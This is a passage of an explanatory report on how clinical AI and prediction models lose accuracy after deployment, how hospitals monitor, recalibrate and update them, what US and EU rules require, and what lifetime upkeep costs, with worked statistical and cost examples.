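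The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination (measured by the AUC) "did not markedly decline". Discrimination would stay stable if many patients' scores fell together, because their order would barely change even as fewer of them reached the 10% threshold. The stable calibration is harder to reconcile with average predictions that fell by two points while deaths did not, although "markedly" allows for some decline.

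Scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020, as patients resumed routine care, so the model at least partly recovered from the shock of the pandemic. A slower change was already under way before the pandemic, with the share of high-risk appointments falling by about a quarter of a point per month.

### Poor fit from the start

A model can be inaccurate from the start, so one poor result doesn't show that it has lost accuracy. The usual example is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, mentioned earlier, which had an AUC of 0.63 in an independent test published in 2021. Sánchez cites that test in a table as a case of "calibration decay", but to show decay, researchers would need an earlier, better result from the same hospital.

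The model's results varied so much between hospitals that poor fit is the more natural explanation. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), independent tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected weakness is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alert that depends on the order. Epic's other products have a similar problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's models had lower and more variable AUCs in independent tests than the company had reported.

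Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, and the model's definition of sepsis follows an international consensus (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

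| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest health system | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better in every health system but still depends heavily on local conditions. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and another would need 37. Staff would also have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

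These results cover only the first 2 to 17 months after launch, so they can't show how well the new version's accuracy lasts. The alerts may also have made the new version look more accurate by prompting the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. Many patients weren't benefiting from the improvement in August 2025, when 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

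### Version changes in language models

All these changes can affect an LLM tool, and the model itself changes too. Hospitals often access the LLM through a vendor, which replaces its models every few months and eventually withdraws the old ones. Qazi's group, for example, used ChatGPT-4o in its first trial and ChatGPT-5.1 in the next, so a result from the first trial may not hold for the tool doctors use today.

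A new version of a model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at a particular task. Guan and colleagues cite research in which updated versions of GPT-4 followed users' instructions less reliably. In a hospital, such a model could write a discharge summary without the allergy section that the template requires.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-4 a radiology training exam and repeated the questions several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Its accuracy may have fallen by less than 25.5 points, or not at all, because some changes can correct earlier errors. On a 100-question exam, a model could get 80 right, then change 12 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones, and still score 80. The doctors who use it would still face 12 new errors on questions where they had learned to trust it.

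GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the 25.5% is a poor estimate for current clinical tools. But it shows why a hospital can't assume that a tool with the same name and average score will keep giving the same advice.

The LLM is only one part of such a tool. The vendor or hospital also writes standing instructions for it, and an instruction to give shorter answers could lead it to omit a warning about a drug interaction. Tools that retrieve medical sources, such as OpenEvidence, also depend on which sources are in their collection. If the vendor adds a new guideline without removing the old one, the tool may cite either. If nobody adds the new guideline, the advice becomes outdated even though the software hasn't changed.

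An LLM can answer the same question differently even when the model, instructions and sources stay the same, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Sandy Aronson, a technology executive at Mass General Brigham in Boston, told KFF Health News that his team found this in a tool meant to help genetic counsellors find research on DNA variants. The tool gave different results when asked the same question several times in a short period.

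This randomness is separate from drift but makes drift harder to measure. Suppose a tool changes 10 of its 100 answers when a hospital repeats the same questions on the same day. If it changes 12 after an upgrade, the upgrade may have had no effect. Some of GPT-4's changed answers on the radiology exam could also have been random.

### How common decay is

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of a deployed risk score, found little decay in ordinary years. The US Veterans Health Administration calculates the score for more than five million patients to predict whether each will die or go into hospital within 90 days. The study found no significant drift in scores from 2016 to 2018, but by 2020 the share of high-risk patients who had one of these outcomes had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

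Most of that drop probably reflects a fall in the share of all patients who died or went into hospital, from 3.76% to 2.97% over the same period, rather than a worse model. The analysis counted the top 10% of patients as high-risk each year, however low their actual risk, so the 18.3% would have fallen to about 14.5% even if the score had ranked patients exactly as well as before. The AUC was also stable. But the predicted risks had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk, for whom they matter most.

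Older evidence from the same health system shows calibration worsening without a sudden change. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models built on patients admitted in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The models kept AUCs of around 0.75 but came to overestimate risk as kidney injury became less common.

The effect of time on model accuracy varies widely. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from the earlier period. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted death remained effective for more than a year before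 gradually declining.

Some models have stayed accurate even through the pandemic. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) describes a lung cancer model, built for research, that kept its calibration and had an AUC of 0.84 when tested on later patients. LACE+, a readmission score in daily use at Vanderbilt, stayed broadly accurate from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year of that period, patients may have returned to hospital less often than it predicted. Vanderbilt uses the score to judge the quality of its care, so this could mean either that care had improved or that the score had begun to drift.

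LACE+ and the suicide-risk program are weak examples of performance drift, although Davis and colleagues present both as illustrations of it. One score's performance barely changed, and the other's worsened because the hospital applied it to different patients.

These studies can't show what share of deployed models lose accuracy. Researchers are probably more likely to examine a model after a pandemic or a run of complaints, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But a model that nobody checks never appears in the literature, however badly it performs. Parikh, whose own hospital found its problem in a routine check, told KFF Health News that many institutions don't routinely monitor their tools.

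## Monitoring, revalidating and updating a model

A hospital has to check a model's accuracy on a schedule to catch a decline before it harms patients. Staff log the model's inputs and outputs, find out what happened to the patients, and test whether accuracy has changed. If it has, they look for the cause, repair the model, test it on recent local data, release it, and resume monitoring.

Few hospitals seem to do all of this. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found mostly improvised methods at American health systems. One senior informatics doctor recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything".

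### Logging inputs and outputs

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitoring routine for one model, Control Tower, in unusual detail. The model predicts which patients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness. It uses 126 variables and makes about 80,000 predictions a day.

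A monitoring platform compares the last two weeks of data with the data used to train the model. It shows whether each variable has shifted, how often values are missing, how the risk scores are distributed and how many predictions the model made each day. Four data scientists take turns, a month each, checking it every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check catches problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check leaves time for repairs before the next weekend. If nothing is wrong, a check takes five to ten minutes.

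The platform showed a gradual fall in recorded tests for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when the heart is damaged. The hospitals had adopted a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise. The team found this fault without needing data on patient outcomes, and then linked the new code to the old variable.

Checks like these also raise false alarms. The platform marks a variable red if it differs from the training data at the 5% significance level, so about six of the 126 variables would turn red even if nothing had changed. With so much data, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. The platform therefore shows how much each variable matters to the model, so staff can investigate the important ones first.

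They can miss real problems too. A common measure of change is the *population stability index*. It divides patients into categories, calculates the following for each category, and adds up the results:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The usual rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 indicates stability. In the Pennsylvania cancer model, the share of appointments with no recent blood tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, which gives an index of only 0.02. This change would have counted as stable, although it probably accounted for about a third of the fall in the model's average prediction. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* says more generally that indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients.

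### Finding out what happened to patients

The hospital needs the true outcomes to measure accuracy, and some take months or years to learn. The Pennsylvania model predicts death within 180 days, so the hospital must wait six months to fully score today's predictions. In breast screening, a cancer that the software and the radiologist both missed may go undetected for two years.

While they wait for outcomes, staff can watch measures that are available immediately. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer-care model whose developers tracked its performance every week. They could check the number of predictions, the stability index and the average predicted risk right away, and the AUC and the rate of emergency visits once the outcomes were known. During the 77-day assessment, the early measures showed two weeks in which a faulty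 connection to the health record had sharply reduced the number of predictions.

Another substitute is checking a model against other models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) presents a system that uses an ensemble (a group of models) to estimate the uncertainty of each result from a radiology program that looks for bleeding in the brain. This gives the doctor an immediate warning. But as with the traffic light that Qazi's group tested, models with the same weakness may all produce the same wrong answer.

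A hospital doesn't learn of some outcomes because patients may go elsewhere for later treatment. Vanderbilt's readmission figures, for example, may have left out people who returned to a different hospital. A more serious problem is that doctors mostly test the patients the tool flags.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 80 of them, along with 500 healthy people. If doctors test only the 580 flagged patients, they find just the 80 cases the tool caught, so its sensitivity looks like 100% instead of 80%. The 20 cases it missed are among the 9,420 patients nobody tested.

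The hospital could test a random tenth of the unflagged patients, or 942 people. It would expect to find two cases among them, and multiplying by ten gives the 20 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 80%. But this estimate depends on about two patients. There is a 12% chance that the sample would contain none of the missed cases, and the tool's measured sensitivity would again be 100%.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that a common way to monitor AI was to compare its results with radiologists' past reports. This takes little extra work because the reports already exist. However, if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, the report is not independent of that result, and any AI error the radiologist accepted will count as a correct answer.

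### How many patients a check needs

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor AI with a series of formal statistical tests. The hospital decides in advance how large a loss of accuracy it will tolerate and how often it will accept a false alarm. It first tests whether the data have changed and, if they have, whether accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerated amount. This order saves work, but if the first test misses a change, the hospital never runs the second.

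The main obstacle is the number of patients. Suppose a tool found 90% of patients with a condition at launch, and the hospital wants to know whether its sensitivity has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

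The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by chance at each level of sensitivity. Among 69 patients, the tool should miss about 7 if nothing has changed and about 14 if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The hospital would raise the alarm at 12 misses. (The formula is an approximation. With that rule, the exact chances are 4% for a false alarm and 75% for detecting the fall.)

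All 69 patients must have the condition, so if 1% of patients have it, the hospital needs outcomes for about 6,900 people. To detect a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, it needs about 250 patients with the condition, or 25,000 in all.

Even these figures assume that the original 90% was exact. If that 90% also came from a sample, the hospital needs about 157 patients with the condition from each period. And if the hospital repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every three months, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within three years.

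A small hospital can't meet these numbers quickly. In the MASAI trial's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that appeared either at screening or before the next round. At that rate, a hospital that screens 5,000 women a year would have about 40 cancers annually and need 21 months to reach 69. It might then wait up to two more years for the last missed cancers to appear, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the software.

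One answer is to combine data from several hospitals. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* suggests doing this through the networks that hospitals already use to exchange health records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a federated version for radiology, but only in a computer simulation. In this version, hospitals can contribute to shared monitoring without pooling their patients' records.

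But combined data can hide a failure at one hospital. If ten hospitals of equal size share a tool and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% at one of them, overall sensitivity falls only to 86%. A small hospital still needs its own checks, but these can focus on measures that quickly gather enough data, such as the share of patients flagged. When Google's mammogram-reading AI recalled too many women in London, the researchers could see the problem and correct it within about two weeks, long before anyone could have measured a change in sensitivity.

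### Finding the cause

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic uses 17 radiology AI programs that it built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before Mayo began monitoring its programs more closely in 2024, radiologists were often the ones who reported that a result was missing.

The weekly checks showed that two programs had stopped running. One maps nerve fibres in the brain. Scanner staff had changed the description attached to the images, so the system no longer sent them to the program. The other outlines the prostate for planning radiotherapy, and it had stopped receiving images after a change to the hospital's technical systems. The team repaired the first program's routing and withdrew the second program because another model could already do the same task.

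The problem with a third program took longer to diagnose. The program outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build 3D models, and it failed more and more often during much of 2024. Each failure looked like a separate problem until the annual review examined them together. The program was failing on very large images and very thin slices. Most of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner that often produced such scans, but the program worked on some of its scans, so the scanner itself wasn't the cause.

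When the program failed, the specialists had to prepare an outline from scratch, which took 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes to correct the AI's version. It often ran for more than an hour on a large scan before failing, so they would have finished sooner without it. The team stopped sending it large scans and developed a new model that could handle them.

Cook and colleagues make a good case for monitoring, but none of these examples involves a program that kept running while its answers got worse. The errors in the Control Tower log are similar, and their causes included server restarts, an expired certificate and database updates. The Mayo reports show that regular checks catch broken connections and crashes, but provide much less evidence that the same checks would catch a slow loss of accuracy.

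*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the quality of the output fell. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, was introducing software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. To keep the notes simple, the project team removed a section of the template that automatically listed the diagnoses the doctor had entered during the visit. The accuracy of diagnosis coding then fell from 79% (95% confidence interval 72% to 86%) to 35% (28% to 42%).

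Some notes now described diagnoses that were missing from the visit's official list, while others left out diagnoses that were on it. Some used a vaguer code than the doctor's findings justified. Such mismatches can lead an insurer to refuse payment or make a patient look healthier on paper than they are. The team restored the list and retrained the doctors, and accuracy returned to 80%.

The template caused the problem, so a better AI model would not have solved it. UW Health had an automated system that tracked how often doctors used the software, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. All three measures worsened in the four weeks around the problem, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. The team found the fault through a manual review of 797 visits.

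Since professional coders had spent almost 600 hours on manual reviews, the team then built an LLM checker to take over. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, which shows only that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. For the ten most common diagnoses, the LLM found 66% of the codes that the professionals had assigned. It could probably detect another collapse from 79% to 35%, but it is unreliable for judging whether an individual note is complete. Somebody also has to monitor the checker for drift.

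### Choosing a repair

If the fault is in the data, the hospital should repair the data. Suppose a missing laboratory code makes a model underestimate risk for patients who had that test. Raising everyone's predicted risk would correct the average but make the predictions for other patients too high. If the data are sound and the model no longer fits the patients, the hospital has four main options, from least to most extensive.

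| Repair | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Which patients the tool flags | Fewer false alarms mean more missed patients, or the reverse |
| Recalibration | The predicted risks, but not the order of patients | The average is right while some groups' risks are still wrong |
| Retraining | How the model weighs its data | The new version learns chance patterns or makes new errors |
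| Replacement | The whole model | The new model has no local track record |

A new threshold takes effect immediately, but its full results can take years to appear. After the London researchers raised the mammogram reader's threshold, they could see at once that it recalled fewer women, but not yet how many more cancers it would miss. A new threshold also leaves the displayed risks unchanged, so it doesn't help a surgeon who uses those numbers to advise patients.

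Recalibration corrects the risks themselves. The usual method converts each old prediction, *p*, into a new one, *p′*, with the formula

logit(p′) = α + β × logit(p)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the same log-odds scale that Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists' opinions. Changing α moves all the risks up or down, and changing β spreads them out or pulls them together. If a model is still well calibrated, α is 0 and β is 1. Otherwise, the hospital estimates both numbers from recent patients whose outcomes it knows.

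In the earlier heart surgery example, the model predicted risks of 25% and 2.5%, but the true risks had fallen to 12.5% and 1.25%. Recalibrating with the fitted values α = −0.91 and β = 0.94 turns 25% into 12.5% and 2.5% into about 1.3%. Because recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, it can't help a model that has become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients.

It can also make an old threshold useless. If the hospital had been sending everyone with a predicted risk above 20% to a specialist team, no patient in the example would qualify any longer. The hospital would have to decide again who needs the team.

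Retraining lets the model learn new relationships, such as which symptoms matter after a new disease arrives. Davis and colleagues warn that it also discards what the old model learned from earlier patients. If the recent sample is small, the new model may learn chance patterns and be no more accurate than the old one after recalibration. Guan and colleagues describe the wider trade-off between making a model unstable by retraining too often and letting it decay by retraining too seldom. The data can also be misleading, because treatments that the model prompted will have changed some outcomes.

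For these reasons, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting α and β first and retraining only if that isn't enough. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that retraining should follow an investigation of the cause and never be an automatic response to drift. This is sound advice, but trying the lighter repairs one by one can be wasteful when the cause is already clear. No change to α would have helped the Mayo program that failed on large CT images, because it needed a model that could process them.

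Replacing a model may be the best choice when a better one exists, and the second version of the Epic sepsis model seems to be better than the first. But the hospital then has to choose new alert thresholds. The right threshold for the second version varied widely between health systems, so a hospital that copied one from its old model or from another hospital could get far too many or far too few alerts.

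### Testing and releasing the new version

The hospital should test a repaired model on patients whose data it did not use for the repair, because a model usually appears to perform well on the data used to adjust it. The shortage of patients that limited the check that found the problem also limits this test. If the hospital has only 69 recent cases and uses them all for recalibration, it has none left to test whether the recalibration worked.

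The test should also compare the two versions case by case, because the newer version can make new errors even when the average score is unchanged, as in the earlier exam example.

Releasing the new version in stages limits the harm if the tests missed a fault. For its radiology programs, Mayo first confirms that the right images arrive and that results come back fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try the program in their ordinary work. After that, it usually goes to all users at one site before other sites get it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends recording each version and who approved it, and keeping a plan for going back to the previous one. Going back works well if the update introduced the fault, but if the hospital updated because the old version had become inaccurate, it may have to switch the tool off instead.

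Clinicians need to know when a model has changed or may be performing worse. The Control Tower team tells them with four colours. Blue means everything is normal, and green means a small change in layout. Yellow means performance may be worse, for example because the scores are a day old, and clinicians decide how much to use those scores. Red means they should stop using the tool until the team has repaired it.

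The yellow warning is probably the weakest of these. Clinicians in the knee MRI experiment followed wrong diagnoses despite a similar warning. If a hospital has good reason to doubt a tool's accuracy, hiding its output would probably protect patients better than showing a warning.

### Who acts on an alarm

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to respond to the problems it finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that ties monitoring to specific actions when a system doesn't behave as intended. The framework covers the system's integrity, performance and impact. A sepsis score, for example, could run without faults and rank patients accurately but have no impact because nurses have stopped opening its alerts.

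Hanna, Dennis and colleagues describe monitoring four predictive models in *Beyond the model* (2026). *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites that work and the Mayo radiology review to support scheduled checks, dashboards, a clear route for passing on problems, and ownership shared between technical staff and the people who run the service. Shared ownership seems especially important because a data scientist can see that a variable has vanished but may need someone at the scanner to explain that its label has changed.

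Wang and Wang also point out that a dashboard doesn't provide the staff time, vendor cooperation or authority needed to solve a problem. Davis and colleagues note that some licences forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a purchased model, and that vendors may not document how they trained it. A hospital in that position can change the threshold if the product allows it, report the problem and wait, or switch the tool off.

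LLMs make it harder to decide what to monitor, because one model may write discharge summaries, answer patients' messages and search records. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the abilities these tasks share, such as summarising, instead of checking every task separately. This would save a lot of work, and a fault in summarising would probably affect several tasks at once. But this kind of monitoring would not have caught the problem at UW Health, where the fault was in the template for a single task, so hospital staff would still need to read some of the finished documents.

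### Rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to an approved medical device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. This discourages frequent updates. A 2022 law therefore allows the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

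The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company that makes software for reading mammograms could plan to extend it to a new brand of X-ray machine. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. A change outside the plan still needs the usual review. Plans can include adjustments for individual hospitals, but they cover only changes that the manufacturer has proposed and the FDA has authorised. They don't give a hospital permission to recalibrate a device on its own.

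A change control plan makes it easier to repair a device, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. Reporting depends on someone connecting the harm to the software, which is unlikely when a program gradually misses a few more cancers. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged companies to include a performance monitoring plan when they submit an AI device, but the agency does not generally require one.

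A 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues examined the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices and found that 9.0% of the documents included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. Dolin and colleagues appear to be citing this review when they make the broader claim that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such surveillance. A company may monitor its device in other ways, or have a plan that the public summary doesn't mention. The 9% is good evidence that companies disclose little about surveillance, but it doesn't show that the other 91% have no plan.

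The European Union's rules on medical devices are stricter on this point. Every manufacturer must have a surveillance system and actively collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout the device's life. Most diagnostic software is in a risk class that also requires regular safety reports, at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for the class below. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these rules, including the schedule for safety reports.

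The EU's AI Act will add duties once its rules for high-risk systems apply to medical devices. Providers will have to monitor performance under a written plan, which device makers can combine with their existing surveillance. Hospitals will have to monitor the system in use, tell the provider about risks and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act also has a rough equivalent of the American change plans. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new one.

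*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify how to detect drift. A manufacturer could therefore meet the monitoring requirement with a method that is unlikely to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Rules written for manufacturers also don't fully cover models that hospitals build for themselves. In the United States, these models usually reach patients without FDA review, so their monitoring depends largely on the hospital's policy. European law exempts many in-house devices from full certification but requires the hospital to review its experience of using them and correct any problems it finds.

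## What upkeep costs and who pays

Regulators leave much of the monitoring and repair to hospitals, which have to find the staff and money for it in every year that a tool is in use. Over a tool's whole life, the hospital's costs add up as follows:

lifetime cost = validation and integration + years of use × (licence + hosting + monitoring + revalidation + updating + checking) + withdrawal

Integration means connecting the tool to the hospital's other systems and training staff to use it. Hosting is the cost of the computers that run it, and checking is the time clinicians spend reviewing its output. (The formula assumes that the yearly costs stay the same. If they don't, the hospital has to add up each year separately.)

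Some of these costs don't appear as new expenses in a hospital's accounts. If a nurse spends half an hour a day correcting AI drafts, the hospital pays her the same salary as before but loses whatever she would otherwise have done in that time. Wang and Wang therefore distinguish between the work, the value of the time it takes, and the money the hospital spends. Similarly, a saved hour doesn't reduce the budget unless the hospital cuts overtime, employs fewer people or treats more patients.

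### What hospitals have measured

The most quoted figure is $217,138, the cost of validating a program built by Duke University researchers and integrating it into clinical work. The program finds patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) reports this cost and estimates that repeating the work at every multihospital system in the United States would cost $38.8 million in total. That total is about 179 times the Duke figure, so it assumes that no system would save money by learning from another.

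A figure of "over $200,000" per model also circulates as a Stanford estimate. It appears in *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, *NEJM Catalyst*, 2024), which describes how Stanford Health Care assesses AI tools before adopting them. But that article cites the Duke article for the number, so the two figures are a single measurement. Ferrum Health's sales page *Explore your AI Deployment Cost* gives the figure as $202,000 per model, "validated by NEJM Catalyst", and a calculator uses it to show hospitals with several tools how much Ferrum's product could save them. The figure comes from one kidney program from 2017, so it is a weak basis for pricing ten imaging programs today.

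Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. One person working full time could do that work in three weeks, so most of those months probably went on waiting for data, meetings and approvals. A hospital that budgets only for the hours may underestimate how long it will have to use an unaudited model.

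Computing for clinical AI can be cheap. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Pennsylvania platform that uses AI to look for fatty liver on abdominal CT scans. Computing and storage cost about $5,000 per 10,000 scans, or 50 cents each. A software engineer spent six months building the platform, and the hospital's information staff spent 0.6 to 1.2 months setting it up. The same staff spend about 0.3 months a year, or roughly 48 hours, maintaining it.

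That maintenance figure probably leaves out a lot. The project team meets every week, and if six people attend for an hour, the meetings take about 300 hours a year. In one 60-day period, network faults stopped the results for 207 of 991 processed scans from reaching the radiologists' systems, which suggests that the platform needed more attention than it was getting. But an engineer with current AI coding tools could probably build something similar in less than six months.

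### The cost of checking

Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University provide the best illustration of how cash and staff time differ. In October 2024 their nurses began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM, to draft the notes they hand over to the next shift. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, report that the three hospitals together paid $1,871 for the LLM in October and $2,464 in December. Nurses completed more than 100,000 handover notes a month, so each draft cost about two cents. (The bill rose by almost a third in two months while the number of notes rose by only 4%, so steady use doesn't guarantee a steady bill.)

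Nurses had to review, correct and confirm each draft, which took about 1.7 minutes on average, or roughly 3,000 hours in October. Chen and colleagues value a nurse's time at $10 an hour, so the reviewing would be worth about $30,000, or 16 times the LLM bill. The reviewing time seems to be estimated rather than measured, because it makes up about 87% of the total time per note in every hospital, shift and month. But the total was only slightly longer, at just under two minutes, so the comparison would hold anyway. The hospitals would save far less from a free LLM than from drafts that needed less correction. Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month.

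None of this makes the tool a bad purchase, because nurses previously took about four minutes to write each note themselves. Chen and colleagues estimate that the hospitals saved between 474 and 981 hours a month, worth $4,740 to $9,810. This estimate may be too low, because they multiplied the time saved per note by the number of patients, and nurses write about five notes per patient. Multiplying the number of notes by the 63 seconds saved per note in their statistical model gives about 1,900 hours a month.

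The comparison has weaknesses, since it uses only one month of data from before the change and includes no hospitals without the LLM. The costs cover only the LLM's use, not the work of redesigning the note, writing instructions for each part of it and connecting the LLM to the record systems. During testing, the LLM sometimes gave an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The team eventually stopped using it for vital signs, and the costs also leave out the staff time spent on that fix.

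Chen and colleagues caution that the hours saved are not budget savings. The hours may still be valuable, because by May 2025 a nursing shortage had cut the three hospitals' working capacity from 2,675 acute beds to 2,195.

In Taiwan, checking replaced a longer task, but a program that adds a flag or a score gives clinicians something extra to check. If a program makes 50,000 recommendations a year and clinicians spend 30 seconds checking each, the work takes about 417 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs the hospital about $62,500 a year, for which it receives no invoice. If clinicians spent only ten seconds on each, the cost would fall to about $21,000, but the accounts wouldn't show whether they had become quicker at spotting errors or had stopped looking for them.

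### A five-year total for one tool

The table below combines these figures for a hypothetical imaging program that makes 50,000 recommendations a year. It leaves out inflation and uses numbers from tools that have little in common, so it can show how the costs fit together but shouldn't be used as a budget.

| Cost | Source of the number | Five-year total | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and integration | Duke's cost for its kidney program, rounded | $217,000 | Cash (assumed) |
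| Licence, including support | Assumed: $50,000 a year | $250,000 | Cash |
| Hosting | Pennsylvania's 50 cents per scan | $125,000 | Cash |
| Monitoring | Assumed: 200 hours a year at $100 | $100,000 | Staff time |
| Revalidation | Half of Stanford's 115 hours, every year (assumed), at an assumed $100 an hour | $28,750 | Staff time |
| Updating | Assumed: 200 hours a year at $100 | $100,000 | Staff time |
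| Checking by clinicians | Assumed: 30 seconds each at $150 an hour | $312,500 | Staff time |
| Withdrawal | Assumed: 250 hours at $100 | $25,000 | Staff time |
| Total | | $1,158,250 | $592,000 cash, $566,250 staff time |

The licence fee, which a vendor's offer would show, is only about a fifth of the total cost. Nearly half is staff time, which the hospital could easily leave out when deciding whether to buy the program.

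The time clinicians spend checking recommendations is the largest cost and one of the least certain. If each check takes a minute, the five-year total rises to about $1.47 million, and if it takes ten seconds, the total falls to about $950,000. If the program replaces some of clinicians' existing work, as the Taiwanese drafts did, checking might add nothing to what the hospital already spends. A hospital could time a few dozen checks in an afternoon, which would improve the estimate more than another hosting quote would.

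### What economic evaluations leave out

Published evaluations mostly conclude that medical AI saves money or is good value. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 of them and found that only 28% counted the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation. One reason is that 63% of the evaluations covered tools at an early stage of development, with little testing in real care, and researchers can't measure upkeep until a hospital has had to maintain the tool.

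These omissions mostly favour the AI, because the care it is compared with has no AI to install or monitor. Suppose the imaging program in the table avoids $200,000 in treatment costs a year, or $1 million over five years. An evaluation that counted only the licence and hosting would put the program's cost at $375,000 and report a saving of $625,000. With all costs included, the program would lose about $158,000.

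The program could still be worth running despite that loss. Health economists usually divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it produces, often measured in *quality-adjusted life years*, each equal to one year in full health. If the program also gave patients a total of ten such years, each would cost about $16,000, which most rich countries would consider good value. The full accounts would then show that the program buys health at a reasonable price but doesn't save money, a difference that matters to a hospital with no money to spare.

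An evaluation that leaves out upkeep but assumes the tool stays accurate includes the benefit of maintenance without its cost. An evaluation of an unmaintained tool would have to let accuracy fall over time where drift is likely.

Leaving out costs can also hide a tool's benefits. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that all the studies it included counted direct medical costs, but only four counted indirect ones. Indirect costs usually include patients' lost working time, so omitting them could make a tool that gets people home sooner look worse than it is. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (2026) found that methods of estimating costs varied widely because so little data came from real use.

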